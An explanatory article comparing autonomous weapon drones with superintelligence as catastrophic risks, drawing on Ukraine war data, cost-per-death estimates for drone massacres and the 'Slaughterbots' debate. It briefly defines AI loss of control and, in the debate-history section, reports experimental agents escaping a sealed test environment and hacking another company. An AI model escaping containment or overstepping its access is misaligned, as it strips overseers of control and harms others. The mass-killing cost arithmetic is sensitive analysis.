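# Cheap Autonomous Drones and Superintelligence Compared as Catastrophic Risks

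## What exactly is being compared?

A drone is an aircraft with no one on board, flown by a remote pilot or by its own software. Superintelligence is a so far hypothetical AI that greatly outperforms the best humans at virtually all intellectual tasks. Writers on technology and war have described each as a threat to humanity. They fear drones because factories can make small armed ones by the million and software can now aim them, and superintelligence because people might be unable to control a mind much more capable than their own. Which threat is larger depends a good deal on how the terms are defined, and people who argue about it often define them differently.

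### Who picks the target

For this comparison, armed drones differ most in the moment at which a human stops choosing.

Humans make the decisions throughout a remotely piloted drone's flight. The crew of an American Predator, for example, steers it from the ground over a radio link, watches its video and decides whether to fire. According to *Near-Term Risk*, a 2013 post on the forum LessWrong, about 70 countries had begun developing such aircraft.

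Other drones fly the last stretch themselves after a human picks the target. The Ukrainian firm The Fourth Law makes one called the Lupynis-10-TFL-1, which dozens of Ukrainian units use. NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) describes a test outside Kyiv in which a pilot steered the drone, picked out an old car on a dirt road and waited for the signal that the software had locked on. He then let go of the control stick, and the drone flew itself to the car. The onboard computer takes over for only the last 500 metres. The firm values this feature because such drones are hard to jam.

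An autonomous weapon, once switched on, selects and attacks targets without a further human decision. *Autonomous weapon systems and international humanitarian law*, a paper from the International Committee of the Red Cross, explains that the weapon strikes when its sensors find a match for a general target profile, so the user does not choose, or even know, which particular thing or person it will strike, or exactly when or where.

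In a recent example, a Russian drone killed three civilians at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, a city in southern Ukraine, on 6 July 2026. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of a New York Times investigation, reports that Ukrainian experts who examined wreckage from such attacks found cameras and small computers but no antennas that would have let an operator steer. They believe someone programmed the drone to fly to the petrol station and its software picked the final target there. According to *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026), experts think these were the first people Russia had killed with no human in the loop.

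Robert Sparrow, a philosopher at Monash University who has called for a ban on autonomous weapons, is not sure the case qualifies. Interviewed for Jacobin's *The Killer AI Robots Are Already Here* (2026), he pointed out that humans had chosen the petrol station, the kind of object to hit and the moment of launch. He also thought the capability was old. The Israeli Harpy, a much earlier weapon, flies around an area on its own and attacks an air-defence radar if someone switches one on. The Harpy arguably fits the Red Cross definition better than the Zaporizhzhia drone does, because its user doesn't know which radar it will hit, or whether there will be one. Three things seemed new to Sparrow in July: the Russians had done it, they had used a widely available chip, and civilians had died.

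Autonomy matters to catastrophic risk mainly because it lets an attacker use far more drones. In an interview with Crowder (2017), Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who campaigns for a treaty on these weapons, said that anyone who wants a few dozen armed drones may as well use human pilots, who were more effective at the time, but that anyone who wants tens of thousands has to hand the targeting to software. The supply of pilots then no longer limits the killing, much as Google can serve a billion customers without a billion employees. Russell therefore classes autonomous weapons as weapons of mass destruction, meaning weapons with which a few people can kill very many, though others dispute the label.

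(Many drones are not automatically a swarm. In a swarm the drones coordinate with one another. The half-dozen that flew together at Zaporizhzhia gave off no radio signals, so they were probably just several drones launched at once.)

### Faster, more, better

The usual definition of superintelligence comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998) described it as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. His 2014 book *Superintelligence* distinguished three forms that such an intellect might take: speed, collective and quality. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to the chapter on these forms, illustrates them with a baker, who can improve by baking a cake faster, baking more cakes, or baking better cakes.

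*Speed superintelligence*, Pablo's entry in the Effective Altruism Forum's wiki, gives Bostrom's definition of the first form as a mind with the abilities of a typical human mind that runs much faster. If an ordinary baker's mind ran a thousand times faster than normal, she could plan the week's orders between two ticks of the clock. But a cake would still need forty minutes in the oven, which would feel to her like about four weeks. Bostrom expected the outside world to seem very slow to such a mind.

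A collective superintelligence is a large number of lesser minds whose joint performance far exceeds that of any human or present organisation. It does best at work that divides into parts, and its owner can improve it by adding minds or organising them better. It is much worse at speeding up a single task. As *Superintelligence 5* notes, a person who ran at ten times normal speed would find a fact on the internet ten times sooner, while ten people searching side by side would find it only a bit sooner than one. Companies and governments are already modest collective intelligences, and they tend to move more slowly than the people in them.

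Quality superintelligence is the hardest of these to picture, because all the examples we have are less intelligent than we are. In *Quality superintelligence*, Pablo and Leo define it as a system at least as fast as a typical human mind but qualitatively much more intelligent. Bostrom's analogy is the gap between humans and other animals. A quality superintelligence would surpass the baker roughly as much as she surpasses her dog, which could not follow a recipe even with a year to do it or nine other dogs to help.

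Bostrom thought that any one of these forms of superintelligence could in time build the others, so that they differ in what they do well at first but not in what they could eventually achieve. None of them is defined by having many bodies. Ten thousand coordinating drones make a very large swarm, but they are not a collective superintelligence, because their joint thinking falls far short of one person's.

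### Weapon or agent

Even an autonomous drone is a weapon that somebody uses. Yaroslav Azhnyuk, who runs The Fourth Law, told NPR that his drones are "sort of calculators", no more likely to rise up than a warehouse of artillery shells. He sells the drones, but campaigners against such weapons agree with him on this point. Russell told Crowder that a very senior American defence official had assured him that autonomous weapons posed no risk of taking over the world like Skynet, the runaway AI of the *Terminator* films. Russell was worried instead about people, who could launch as many of the weapons as they wanted.

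A superintelligence might also be a tool that obeys its owner, but many people fear an agent with aims of its own. Misalignment is a mismatch between what an AI pursues and what its makers or users intend. If a misaligned AI is capable enough, the result may be loss of control, meaning that people can no longer correct it or shut it down.

Commenters under *Near-Term Risk* were already arguing over this in 2013. One wrote that the trouble with killer drones was that people had given them too much power, not that they were too smart. Another thought it hardly mattered whether a machine got its power over people by being given a gun or by outsmarting them. The post's author disagreed, saying the danger in question was the power that obedient machines give to the humans who command them.

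The two dangers call for different evidence. The danger from drones depends on who would want to kill on a vast scale and whether anyone could stop them. Treaties and deterrence can sometimes restrain such people. A misaligned superintelligence could cause a disaster that nobody wanted, and a treaty could bind only the people building it.

### When a catastrophe is existential

A global catastrophe kills a substantial share of the world's people. An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or a collapse or loss of power from which humanity never recovers. The Black Death killed a third or more of Europe's population in the fourteenth century, and Europe recovered. A plague that killed the same share of the world's people would be a global catastrophe, but not an existential one if humanity recovered as Europe did. An existential catastrophe could also happen without any deaths, if an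 AI or a dictator with an unbeatable robot army permanently took power over everyone.

"Substantial" is vague, and writers set different thresholds for it. A war that killed fifty million people today would kill about 0.6 per cent of the world's population, which would not count as substantial by many standards. In *Could slaughterbots wipe out humanity?*, Turchin sets a threshold near the maximum, defining a global catastrophe as the death of all or almost all human beings. He concludes that drone swarms alone are unlikely to become an existential risk, although autonomous weapons could contribute to the collapse of civilisation in a new world war. This conclusion does not rule out a drone war that kills hundreds of millions of people, since that could still fall below his threshold.

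### What "larger" could mean

The two dangers can be compared on four measures: how soon the disaster could come, how likely it is, how many people it would kill, and how well humanity could recover. Anyone who calls one danger larger has to choose among these measures or find a way to combine them.

Some invented figures show how much hangs on the choice. Suppose that over the next twenty years there is a 2 per cent chance of a drone war that kills a tenth of the world's 8 billion people, after which the rest rebuild, and a 1 per cent chance that a misaligned superintelligence kills everyone. Drones are then twice as likely to cause a global catastrophe, so by that measure they are the larger threat. Now take expected deaths, which are the probability of an event multiplied by the deaths it would cause:

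- drones: 0.02 × 800 million = 16 million
- superintelligence: 0.01 × 8 billion = 80 million

By this measure superintelligence is five times worse. And if the question is about existential catastrophe, drones drop out of the example altogether.

The ranking by expected deaths is also fragile. If the chance of the AI disaster is 0.1 per cent, its expected deaths are 8 million, half the figure for drones. The two are equal at 0.2 per cent, and nobody can measure the chance of an unprecedented event that precisely. The ranking by recoverability doesn't depend on these probabilities, because only the AI disaster leaves no survivors. Someone who also counts the generations who would never be born will multiply by a number far larger than 8 billion, and may rank superintelligence first even if its probability seems negligible.

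A probability also means little without a time period. If most of the drone risk fell in the first ten of those twenty years and most of the AI risk in the second ten, a defence ministry planning five years ahead would have good reason to worry about drones first. The timing of AI also affects the drone risk. One of Turchin's conditions for drones to become a global danger is that artificial general intelligence, an AI with broadly human-level abilities, arrives late relative to progress in narrower AI and in manufacturing. If it arrives early, nobody will have had time to build the drone armies he has in mind.

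Two people can agree on every number and still disagree about which is "the larger threat". Someone who says drones probably means that a drone catastrophe would come sooner or is more likely, while someone who says superintelligence probably means that a catastrophe it caused would kill more people or be harder to recover from.

### The argument since 2013

The novelist Daniel Suarez gave a TED talk in 2013 against what he called lethal autonomy, the ability of a robot to kill a human without a human making the decision. According to *Near-Term Risk*, he feared for democracy more than he feared a high death toll, because such machines would let a few people concentrate a very large amount of power. He wanted laws against making them. *Near-Term Risk* also describes a search for an organisation working on the problem, which found none. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a natural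 place to look, was interested in the existential risk from artificial general intelligence.

Not everyone kept the subjects apart. Russell's *What if* was written for a 2015 World Economic Forum session on what would happen if machines outsmarted us all, but it is almost entirely about autonomous weapons. Two years later he led the effort to make "Slaughterbots", a film of under eight minutes in which a company chief shows off tiny face-recognising killer drones and terrorists later use them to attack a university campus. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, paid for it. The film got millions of views, and people disputed how realistic it was. Turchin records that some people in AI safety also complained that such weapons could never be an existential risk and so only distracted from superintelligence.

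In the late summer and autumn of 2026, industry whistleblowers and the American senator Bernie Sanders were warning of an AI apocalypse, while Jacobin introduced its interview with Sparrow by reminding readers that AI weapons were already killing people. Muir (2026) argued in *Forget the Terminator* that the change was far more dangerous because it was gradual, unlike the sudden awakening of robots in films. Gordon (2026) addressed both worries in *It's Time to Rein in Lethal AI Drones*, which opens with two experimental OpenAI agents that had escaped a sealed test environment and hacked another AI company.

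In November the states that belong to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the UN forum for these talks, met in Geneva and failed to open treaty negotiations. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes this to American and Russian opposition. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that Russia would not accept the word "negotiate" in the final report, and that the states promised instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" whose legal status they left open. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, which had funded "Slaughterbots" nine years earlier, called the agreement empty and said it would drag out discussions for years.

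## What can cheap drones do in war today?

Most of the figures on cheap drones in war are from the war between Russia and Ukraine. Nearly all of them come from governments that are fighting or companies that sell drones, and both have reasons to make drones look effective. Some of the figures can at least be used to check others.

### Ten million a year

President Volodymyr Zelensky said in July 2026 that Ukraine was making 10 million drones a year and aiming for 20 million (Struck-Feshchenko, 2026, *Zelensky Says Ukraine Produces 10 Million Drones a Year*). Most of them are FPV ("first-person view") drones, small aircraft that pilots steer using the picture from an onboard camera. RBC-Ukraine's *Цьогоріч в Україні виробили 8-9 мільйонів FPV-дронів*, a November report, gives an estimate of 8 to 9 million FPV drones for the year. This fits Zelensky's total and makes it more credible, since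 he may have reason to exaggerate to impress allies and discourage Russia, but both figures come from the Ukrainian side.

Other claims fit less well. The blogger Noah Smith wrote in May that Ukraine was using around 60,000 FPV drones a day, in an essay that DeLong republished as *All Non-Drone Militaries Are Obsolete*. That rate would consume about 22 million drones a year, more than twice what Ukraine makes, so it was either a peak or a mistake. In October, Powers (2026) reported the defence ministry's figures under the headline *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry*, but the ministry was describing deliveries to its own procurement agency, which were almost 3.7 times those in the same period of 2025. Part of that growth may be money moved to drones from other weapons. Kramer (2026) reports in *Political Turmoil Will Not Derail Killer Robot Program, Ousted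 Minister Says* that Mykhailo Fedorov, defence minister for the first half of 2026, said he had raised the share of the weapons budget spent on drones and other new technology from 60 to 90 per cent.

Long-range drones are far scarcer than short-range ones. Ukraine makes about 300 a day and wants to make 1,000, according to Militarnyi's *Ukraine Plans to Launch 1,000 Long-Range Drones Per Day Against Russia* (2026).

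President Vladimir Putin said in April 2025 that Russia had made 1.5 million drones in the past year and needed many more, according to *Autonomous Systems Wage War*, an article from DeepLearning.AI. Since then, Russia has expanded its production site at Alabuga, in Tatarstan. *A war of drones* (Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi, 2026) describes new assembly buildings going up there all year, with parts and raw materials arriving from China.

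The prices come mostly from Yaroslav Azhnyuk, the head of The Fourth Law, whom Smith interviewed. He put an FPV drone at $400 to $500, a 155-millimetre artillery shell at about $4,000 and a tank at perhaps $5 million. He also said that Ukraine had made 4 million FPV drones in 2025 and that China could make 4 billion. The Ukrainian figure is plausible, but the Chinese one is a guess about what the country's industry could do if it tried, from a man whose company supplies drone makers with autonomy software. The price per drone also excludes the cost of the crew and of the drones that miss.

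### Counting the casualties

Ukraine's Defence Ministry said on 27 October that its drones had killed or severely wounded 302,000 Russian soldiers since January, or about a thousand a day. The ministry bases this figure on hits that units record on video in a combat system called Delta and that Brave1, a Ukrainian defence-innovation body, verifies (Rushton, 2026, *302,000 Russian soldiers killed or wounded by Ukrainian drones since January*).

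Video is better evidence than most wartime body counts rest on. But the army awards units points for verified kills, and units exchange the points for more drones and other equipment, so a crew gains from a doubtful claim. This way of counting probably also favors drones over artillery, because drones carry their own cameras.

Ukrainian officials have given two very different figures for the share of Russian casualties caused by drones. The General Staff reported that 46,230 Russian soldiers were killed or put permanently out of action in September, 32,739 of them (about 70 per cent) by drones. Fedorov told Kramer in July that the share was about 95 per cent.

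Different totals may explain the gap. *Enter the killer robots* (Kramer, 2026) reports that in the spring Fedorov put all Russian killed and wounded at about 35,000 a month. The ministry's count of casualties from drones in March was almost 34,000, or about 97 per cent of that total. By September the drone count had barely changed, but the total was 11,000 higher. Either other weapons had suddenly become much deadlier, or the two totals were counted differently. In *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes* (Thomas, 2026), Fedorov also applies the 95 per cent figure to battlefield strikes rather than casualties.

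Fedorov is also the least neutral of these sources. He built his career as minister on drones, lost his job in July after feuding with generals who preferred older methods, and told Kramer that if he went into business he would choose a company working on something like an AI weapon. Seventy per cent is the safer figure, and it matches the estimates of commanders in 2025, who credited drones with up to 70 to 80 per cent.

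Drones have changed how the Russian and Ukrainian armies move. A Ukrainian military spokesman said in September that the "kill zone", the strip along the front where drones can hit anyone in the open, had reached 20 kilometres, and that Russia had largely stopped using tanks in assaults.

### The drones that never arrive

Ukraine's tally counts only hits, but it allows a crude estimate of how many drones are made per casualty. If Ukraine makes 10 million drones a year, it would have made about 8 million by 27 October, or roughly 27 for every Russian soldier on the ministry's list. At Azhnyuk's prices, that is around $12,000 worth of drones per casualty. A single cheap drone is far from certain to kill, though the real hit rate must be better than one in 27. Many drones are used against vehicles or other drones, some are used only for scouting, and some are still in storage.

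Better counts exist for the long-range drones that Russia launches at targets deep inside Ukraine. In the week of 11 to 17 May it launched 2,500 of them. Ukraine was then shooting down a high proportion, largely thanks to interceptor drones, which are small drones that hunt other drones. Russian launches fell over the following weeks. Russia then brought in jet-powered models, about 350 in June and 1,500 in July. Harasym and colleagues found that the gap between drones launched and drones shot down began to widen in June.

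By December the defenders had partly caught up. General Mykhailo Drapatyi, Ukraine's commander-in-chief, said his forces were shooting down 80 per cent of the jet-powered drones (Fenbert, 2026, *Ukraine now shooting down 80% of Russia's jet-powered drones, Drapatyi says*). He has an interest in reporting progress, though he also called the remaining 20 per cent "a bloody awful situation for us". At July's rate of launches, 20 per cent would be 300 drones a month. Ukraine's stated aim was to stop at least 95 per cent of drones and missiles combined.

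(The launch counts for long-range drones include decoys, which Russia sends to draw fire. Shooting one down raises the interception rate and may be just what the attacker wanted.)

### What it costs to stop one

Jamming is the cheapest defence when it works. A transmitter drowns out the radio link between drone and pilot, so the pilot loses the video feed and control of the drone. One jammer can protect everyone near it and needs no ammunition. But jamming does nothing against a drone with no radio link. Some Ukrainian and Russian drones now trail a fibre-optic cable back to the pilot, and others find the target with onboard software.

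Nets are cruder and work the same way however the drone steers. Ukrainian soldiers have hung them over stretches of road, including one between Izium and Sloviansk. A net protects only what is under it, so an advancing army has to leave that protection behind.

A shotgun is probably the best defence for a soldier in the open, though Azhnyuk said most people who try this die. He said there were hundreds, maybe thousands, of cases of soldiers on both sides shooting drones down this way, and told Smith about one Russian who shot down seven before a drone hit him.

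Interceptor drones have done the most to change the economics of defending against drones, because they are cheap too. An army without them may have to fire missiles that cost millions of dollars at drones that cost tens of thousands. Ukraine flew nearly 55 per cent more interceptor sorties in March 2026 than in February, and by May its interceptors had destroyed more than 3,500 drones of various types. But an attacker can quickly reduce this advantage, as the jet-powered drones showed. Ukraine had to develop new interceptors, put them into mass production and, in the meantime, rely more on aircraft and other air defences.

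People who expect the defence to win put their hopes mainly in lasers. Azhnyuk recalled asking a manufacturer about a 10-kilowatt model. It needed about three seconds per FPV drone, and had to start again if the drone dodged. It cost about $3 million, the price of 6,000 drones, and Azhnyuk doubted that it could handle even 600 at once.

The comparison is a little unfair because the laser can be reused. It would recover its cost, excluding crew and electricity, if it shot down 6,000 drones over its working life, and it would also be worth buying if it protected something expensive enough. Azhnyuk's point about time is harder to answer. Shooting down 600 drones at three seconds each takes half an hour, and an attacker with that many has no reason to send them one at a time.

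These defences help only if an army knows it needs them. At a NATO exercise in Estonia in May 2025, about ten Ukrainians playing the enemy mock-destroyed 17 armoured vehicles and made 30 other "strikes" in roughly half a day, against a force that one participant described as walking around without camouflage. This was only an exercise, and the participants who talked about it wanted NATO to change. DeLong sees the same unreadiness in the 2026 war with Iran. He points to American AWACS radar planes destroyed on the ground and suggests that the big US bases in the Gulf have become soft targets. He does not say how many drones were involved or how much it cost to stop the others.

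### Why most drones still have pilots

People still fly most drones, even though software can fly them and jamming can't stop a drone flown that way. In May 2026 Kramer described AI in Ukraine's weapons as still in its infancy. It was most useful for recognising targets, such as by helping a pilot spot a camouflaged tank in a forest.

Autonomous drones can also fail to recognize targets correctly. Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025) explain in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* that the performance of such models can drop sharply in conditions that differ from their training data, even where a person would think the difference irrelevant. For example, a model trained in forests may misidentify vehicles in a desert. Ukraine is trying to fix this with more than 5 million annotated battlefield videos. In the spring, it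 began letting companies from allied countries train models on them.

Price probably matters too. The Nvidia minicomputers that investigators found in Russia's self-targeting drones cost a few hundred dollars each, which could nearly double the cost of a $400 drone. Ukraine also has a diplomatic reason to hold back. According to Small Wars Journal (2026), it takes part in the UN talks on autonomous weapons and officially doesn't field any.

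Jamming is the main reason to make drones more autonomous. A drone is most likely to lose its link to the pilot near the target, where the enemy's jammers are, so software first took over there. Meduza reports that before last summer, neither army had used machine vision at scale except in the final stage of an attack, after a pilot had picked the target.

Once a drone flies without a link to its pilot, letting the software choose the target as well is a fairly small technical step. It would also reduce the need for pilots, who take a couple of months to train and whom both armies now hunt. Some experts quoted in *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* (Kramer, 2026) argue that weapons should one day be required to carry AI, since an artillery shell can't identify what it is about to hit.

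### How much autonomy is in the field

Many drones carry software that finishes an attack after a human has picked the target. In June 2025 Ukraine smuggled 117 drones into Russia and used them to attack bombers at air bases. Ukrainian security agents said that AI took over when drones lost contact with their pilots. Ukraine also uses small swarms, each under a single pilot. One officer said that the pilot sets the target and the drones do the rest.

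The evidence for drones that pick their own targets is much thinner. Fedorov said in July that Ukraine had used one, with no radio connection to a pilot, in strikes on Russian-occupied Crimea, but that nobody was mass-producing it. Meduza knew of no deaths from those strikes. Ukrainian officials say Russia has been testing its own version in Zaporizhzhia since May. Some of those drones failed to explode, and because their software was unencrypted, Ukrainian experts could see which kinds of object it was trained to attack. In September, *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* (Amir, 2026) reported that a Swedish drone had picked and struck its own target with the help of a human-drawn map.

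Manufacturers describe greater autonomy. Azhnyuk told Smith that a soldier can now mark the enemy's area on a smartphone, and the drone will fly there, find the enemy, bomb them, assess the damage and return. But the drone of his that Ukrainian units are known to use flies itself only for the last 500 metres. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, another Ukrainian drone maker, says that in a 2024 test ten of his drones attacked a field near Bakhmut, chose their own targets and killed at least two Russian soldiers. "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead," he said of the area selected for the attack. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, treats the attack as established and as probably the first time autonomous drones killed people. It may well have happened, but the account comes from the drones' manufacturer and Kyiv hasn't confirmed it.

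### Was there an autonomous attack in Libya?

Many people would date the first attack by an autonomous drone to 2020. In a 2021 report, a United Nations panel of experts on Libya wrote that forces allied with the Tripoli government had used drones and other weapons, including the Turkish-made Kargu-2, to pursue retreating fighters of the commander Khalifa Haftar. The panel called the Kargu-2 a lethal autonomous weapon and said that such weapons were programmed to attack without a data link to an operator. It did not identify anyone killed by a Kargu-2 or show that the ones in Libya had been choosing their own targets. The manufacturer, STM, later said that the drone could attack only on an operator's command, though the company had an interest in saying so once the case was notorious.

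Whether the Kargu-2 counts as an autonomous weapon depends first on the definition. The American one, as Simmons-Edler and colleagues quote it, covers any system that "can identify, select, and engage targets" and kill them with no more input from a human. If the Kargu-2 has a mode that can do this, it is an autonomous weapon even when someone flies it by hand. Critics complain that the same wording might cover naval mines. Another definition, influential in the UN debate, requires a machine to expand its own abilities beyond what humans expect, which would exclude the Kargu-2 and nearly every other weapon now in use. Simmons-Edler and colleagues prefer to ask whether a weapon needs machine learning to function and whether the learned part contributes to decisions about lethal force, with or without a human watching. They list the Kargu among the AI-enabled weapons already deployed.

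None of these definitions can establish what happened in Libya, because they describe a type of weapon, not how it was used in a particular attack. A drone that can switch between modes may look the same afterwards whichever one it was in. The Zaporizhzhia investigators could tell that nobody was steering at the end because the drones had no antennas. For Libya, the equivalent evidence would be a log from the drone or testimony from its operators, and the panel's report offered neither. The case is good evidence that weapons capable of autonomous attacks had reached a battlefield by 2020, but weak evidence that one of them selected and killed a person.

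### Civilians

Russian airstrikes with drones, missiles and bombs have killed thousands of Ukrainian civilians. As far as anyone knows, a person chose the target or typed in its coordinates in almost all of these attacks.

Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, told Kramer that the three people who died at the petrol station in Zaporizhzhia would be the first documented civilian deaths from a Russian drone with self-targeting AI. The drone was most likely heading for propane tanks when it hit a wall and exploded near people trying to take cover.

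Nobody has documented a mass killing of civilians by autonomous drones. Castellanos-Jankiewicz was arguing for a treaty in November and had every reason to cite the worst cases. The deaths he cited were those of the soldiers near Bakhmut and the three civilians in Zaporizhzhia. The Israeli army's Lavender differs from these drones because it is an AI system that helped select targets in Gaza, which people then attacked with other weapons.

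Some deaths have probably gone unrecorded. Castellanos-Jankiewicz points out that when a drone flies without a communications link, it can be impossible to learn what it saw or attacked, even afterwards. The deaths of a few soldiers in a field could go unnoticed this way, but a massacre in a town would be much harder to hide.

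## How many people could drone swarms kill?

Nobody has yet killed a large number of people with autonomous drones, so every estimate of how many they could kill relies on calculation, and most of the calculations are short enough to check. They suggest that a moderately wealthy state could afford to kill a hundred thousand people in a city this way, if enough drones got past the city's defenses, but that killing all of humanity with drones is far from feasible.

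### One person, any number of weapons

With ordinary weapons, someone who wants to kill ten times as many people needs roughly ten times as many soldiers, gunners or pilots. Stuart Russell's main argument against autonomous weapons is that they remove this limit, so that one person can launch any number of them. Russell (2022) recalls putting this to diplomats in Geneva in 2015, with the prediction that autonomous weapons would end up as "cheap, selective, scalable weapons of mass destruction". (The talk made him very popular with the ambassadors from Cuba, Pakistan and Venezuela, he says, but not with the Americans or the British.)

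Russell thinks drone swarms could be worse than nuclear weapons in some ways. A swarm would leave no radioactive crater and wouldn't ruin valuable property, so an attacker who wanted the land would have less reason to hold back. Its software could single out the men of fighting age in a city, or the members of one religion. And a drone war could grow gradually from ten deaths to a hundred thousand without crossing a line that everyone recognises, such as the first use of a nuclear weapon.

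Because autonomous drones don't need pilots, a few people could launch a million of them. But somebody still has to pay for the drones, build them and bring them within range, and the drones still have to get past any obstacles and defenses. An attack could grow only until it reached the first of these limits.

### Four hundred dollars a death

Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, put prices on the argument in 2020. In *Why those who care about catastrophic and existential risk should care about autonomous weapons*, he supposed that mass production could bring the cost of a small killer drone down to $100. The rest is arithmetic:

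- If half the drones succeed, each death takes two drones, or $200.
- Doubling this to pay for delivery makes it $400 a death.
- At that price, 100,000 deaths cost $40 million.

Aguirre compared this with a 100-kiloton nuclear strike on downtown San Francisco, which would kill an estimated 200,000 people and injure 400,000. He put the cost of a warhead at tens to hundreds of millions of dollars, on top of billions to develop it. Killing 200,000 people with the drones would cost $80 million. The two weapons are therefore about equally cost-effective to make and use, but the drones are far cheaper to develop.

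Drones look less cost-effective when compared with published estimates of warhead costs. Maas, Lucero-Matteucci and Cooke (2023), in *Military Artificial Intelligence as a Contributor to Global Catastrophic Risk*, collected several, including $4.9 million for an American B61 bomb and $18 million to $53 million for a North Korean warhead. Even at $53 million, a warhead that killed 200,000 people would cost only $265 a death. Maas and colleagues conclude that swarms might be somewhat less cost-effective than most existing weapons of mass destruction, though not dramatically so. A country that already has nuclear weapons would therefore gain little from killing civilians with drones instead. A country without nuclear weapons may find drones much easier to get, because it can make them without fissile material or anything else under tight international control.

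Aguirre's $100 drone was a guess about the near future, and the drones that armies buy cost more and fail more often. Choussat (2026), in *Drone WMDs Don't Need Any New Technology*, gives a price of $500 and writes that 75 per cent of drones never reach their targets. At those figures, each death takes four drones, which cost $2,000, or $4,000 after doubling to cover delivery. Killing 100,000 people would then cost $400 million, ten times Aguirre's total. Choussat also prices the module that lets a drone finish an attack by itself at about $500, and adding one to every drone raises the total to $800 million.

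In Ukraine, it has taken very roughly 27 drones, or $12,000, to cause each Russian casualty. At that rate, 100,000 casualties would cost even more, $1.2 billion, before any extra spending on delivery. Civilians caught without warning would be easier to kill than soldiers, who hide, jam drones and shoot back. But most of the drones in Ukraine have human pilots, and drones without them might miss more often.

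So killing 100,000 people with drones would cost between $40 million and a little over $1 billion, with the true figure probably in the upper part of that range for now. Many governments could afford any of these amounts, but very few terrorist groups could. Getting enough drones would be no great obstacle for a state either, since Ukraine currently produces 400,000 in about two weeks.

### The quarrel over "Slaughterbots"

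In the 2017 film "Slaughterbots", the head of a fictional drone company says a $25 million order is enough to kill half a city. At Aguirre's price, $25 million would be enough to kill 62,500 people, and at Choussat's figures, about 6,000.

Paul Scharre, who had led the working group behind the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, responded to the film within weeks. His think tank, the Center for a New American Security, posted the opening of his article on its website as CNAS's *Why You Shouldn't Fear 'Slaughterbots'* (2017). He granted that the film worked well as propaganda, but called it "very much science fiction". According to Mind Matters' *Slaughterbots* (2018), Scharre agreed that the technology existed but objected to four assumptions about what people would do with it. Russell and Aguirre replied in January 2018 with Max Tegmark and Ariel Conn, and the blog post *The Perils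 Of Loitering Ord(i)nances* (2018) reprints much of their reply.

Scharre doubted that governments would mass-produce small lethal drones as weapons of mass destruction. Russell and his co-authors pointed out that one such drone, the American Switchblade, was already being mass-produced for use against soldiers, and said that an attacker could easily turn it on civilians. They also cited a 2016 test in which the US Air Force released 103 small unarmed drones that flew in a swarm, and found it hard to see why reconnaissance alone would need so many. They expected an arms race to make the weapons smaller, cheaper and far more numerous.

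Russell was right that small armed drones could be built in large numbers. In Breaking Defense's 2019 article *Genocide Swarms & Assassin Drones*, he said that working prototypes were already possible and that mass production was the remaining barrier. Ukraine and Russia now mass-produce small armed drones. In 2017, the Russian ambassador told Russell that autonomous weapons couldn't exist for another 25 or 30 years, but Russia used a self-targeting drone in Zaporizhzhia less than nine years later. Scharre, however, has so far been right about what governments want. They buy drones to hit soldiers, vehicles and other drones, and as far as anyone knows, no government has built a swarm for massacring civilians. That could change quickly, because several governments already have a drone industry, which takes much longer to build than a government takes to change its mind.

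Scharre wrote that the US government was already working on ways to shoot down, jam, hack and ensnare small drones, and that the ones in the film "could be defeated by something as simple as chicken wire". Russell and his co-authors replied with the example of the Blitz, the German bombing of British cities in 1940 and 1941. They wrote that nobody had ever had a stronger motive to find a defence than the British, yet after nine months and 40,000 bomber sorties, British countermeasures were no more than 1.5 per cent effective, which was worse than at the start.

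Neither prediction fits Ukraine very well. Defenders there stop most of the drones sent at them, partly with nets similar to Scharre's chicken wire, so a repeat of the Blitz figure looks too pessimistic. But they had years of war to learn, and a city at peace has almost none of their equipment. Scharre told Breaking Defense that the bigger the threat becomes, the more incentive there is to invest in countermeasures. He is probably right, so the first attack would meet much weaker defences than later ones. The Blitz also supports Scharre in a way his opponents did not mention. Almost every bomber got through, but shelters, evacuation and poor German aim limited civilian deaths to a little over 40,000, or about one for each sortie.

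Another assumption in the film was that governments could not keep military-grade weapons away from terrorists. Scharre accepted that terrorists could make crude autonomous weapons out of hobby drones, because the technology was "already too ubiquitous to stop", but he did not expect them to get military ones in bulk. His opponents replied that mass-produced micro-drones would probably cost less than AK-47 rifles, and that the Islamic State's estimated 2015 budget of $2 billion was enough to buy millions of them if the group could find them on the black market.

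At today's price of $500 a drone, $2 billion would still buy 4 million. But the group also had to pay fighters and run territory, and the claim depends mainly on its condition about the black market. Some military drones already leak to armed groups, which fly models supplied by friendly states in several countries. Nobody has reported a terrorist group with thousands of autonomous anti-personnel drones, perhaps because no state has yet stockpiled such weapons for anyone to sell or steal.

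Finally, Scharre doubted that terrorists could organise a large coordinated attack, even if they had the weapons. Russell and his co-authors thought autonomy would remove this obstacle too. A state can attack with thousands of tanks or aircraft because it has the people to crew them. Terrorist groups lack those people, so they gain the most from weapons that don't need crews. An arms race in autonomous weapons would therefore shift power away from states.

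Scharre (2018), in *Debating Slaughterbots and the Future of Autonomous Weapons*, conceded part of this. He cited two recent attacks by armed groups, one with 13 homemade drones (Turchin counts 31, at about $200 each) on a Russian air base in Syria and the other with three remote-controlled boats on an oil tanker in the Red Sea. He predicted more such attacks, with more drones and more autonomy, and eventually with swarms, but thought it unlikely that any such group would reach the scale of mass destruction. War on the Rocks' *Terrorist Groups, Artificial Intelligence, and Killer Drones* predicts that terrorists will want autonomous weapons but notes that armed groups had used swarms only sparingly. Even Ukraine's security service used only 117 drones in its attack on Russian bomber bases, and the rerun of Aguirre's calculation requires more than three thousand times as many.

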